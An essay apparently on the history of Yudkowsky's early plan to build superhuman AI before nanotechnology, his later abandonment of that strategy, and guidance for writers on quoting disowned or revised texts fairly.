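In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." By "losing" he meant extinction. He was arguing for a strategy of building superhuman AI before advanced nanotechnology, not predicting when either would arrive. The circulating copy was revised in April 2001, so the January 2000 version may have been worded differently.

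Yudkowsky almost certainly believed the sentence when he wrote it in the plan. He had committed his career to building the AI, and his mailing-list message of January 2001 and his 2021 dialogue both show that he expected nanotechnology soon. But he was also trying to attract supporters, which gave him a reason to sound urgent, so the sentence is poor evidence of how sure he was.

Yudkowsky's use of "we" shows that he hoped to speak for a movement, but the movement may not have agreed with him. Drexler expected nanotechnology almost as soon, but someone could accept Drexler's dates and still doubt that superhuman AI was the remedy. To find out how many people shared Yudkowsky's view, a historian would have to read what other subscribers to the mailing lists wrote at the time.

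The date of the change is harder to establish. The plan's notice does not help, because it doesn't mention the race. By 2021 he had publicly called his old forecasts wrong, but the only evidence for a more precise date is his 2008 recollection that who would finish first stopped being his main worry in late 2002.

His recollection is also the main evidence of why he changed. He says in the 2008 essays that he had concluded an AI with the wrong goals would be just as fatal as nanotechnology, so building one first would not "avoid losing". If so, he could have dropped the strategy while still expecting nanotechnology by 2010. The explanation fits what he later did, but he has never said in detail why he expected nanotechnology so early.

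His change of mind doesn't settle whether the sentence was true. Nobody built the weapons he feared by 2010, so people did not need superhuman AI by then to protect themselves. It is still unknown whether they would have needed it if the weapons had been built.

### Quoting a disowned text fairly

A writer could quote the plan fairly and briefly by saying that Yudkowsky wrote "we need to outrace nanotechnology" in version 1.0.10, last modified in April 2001. The writer could add that in a note at the top of that copy, Yudkowsky calls much of the plan obsolete but doesn't mention this claim. Readers would then know which version the writer used, how old it is and what Yudkowsky had said about it.

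One reason to tell readers that an author has rejected a work is fairness to the author. Yudkowsky left many of his early pages online, where critics could find them. If people quote such pages as though they were new, other authors will learn to delete theirs. In 2006 he set a modest condition for critics of *Creating Friendly AI*, that they make clear he had moved on, and they lose nothing by meeting it.

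Writers should also put old opinions in the past tense. "Yudkowsky wants to outrace nanotechnology" is false, although his early writing seems to support it. If he still holds part of an old view, such as the argument that minds tend to preserve their goals, a writer can cite something recent to show it.

Copies of the same text can carry different warnings, so it matters which copy a writer quotes. The mirror copy of *The Singularitarian Principles* has no warning, so a writer who quotes it should also mention the later one.

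Disavowals require the same care, because they also have dates and limits. People who treated the partial correction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a rejection of the whole proposal were as unfair to Yudkowsky as those who quote his old plans as current. A writer can also report an author's explanation of a change without accepting it. Editors print Lukács's preface with his book, as he asked, but readers can still conclude that his original view was right.
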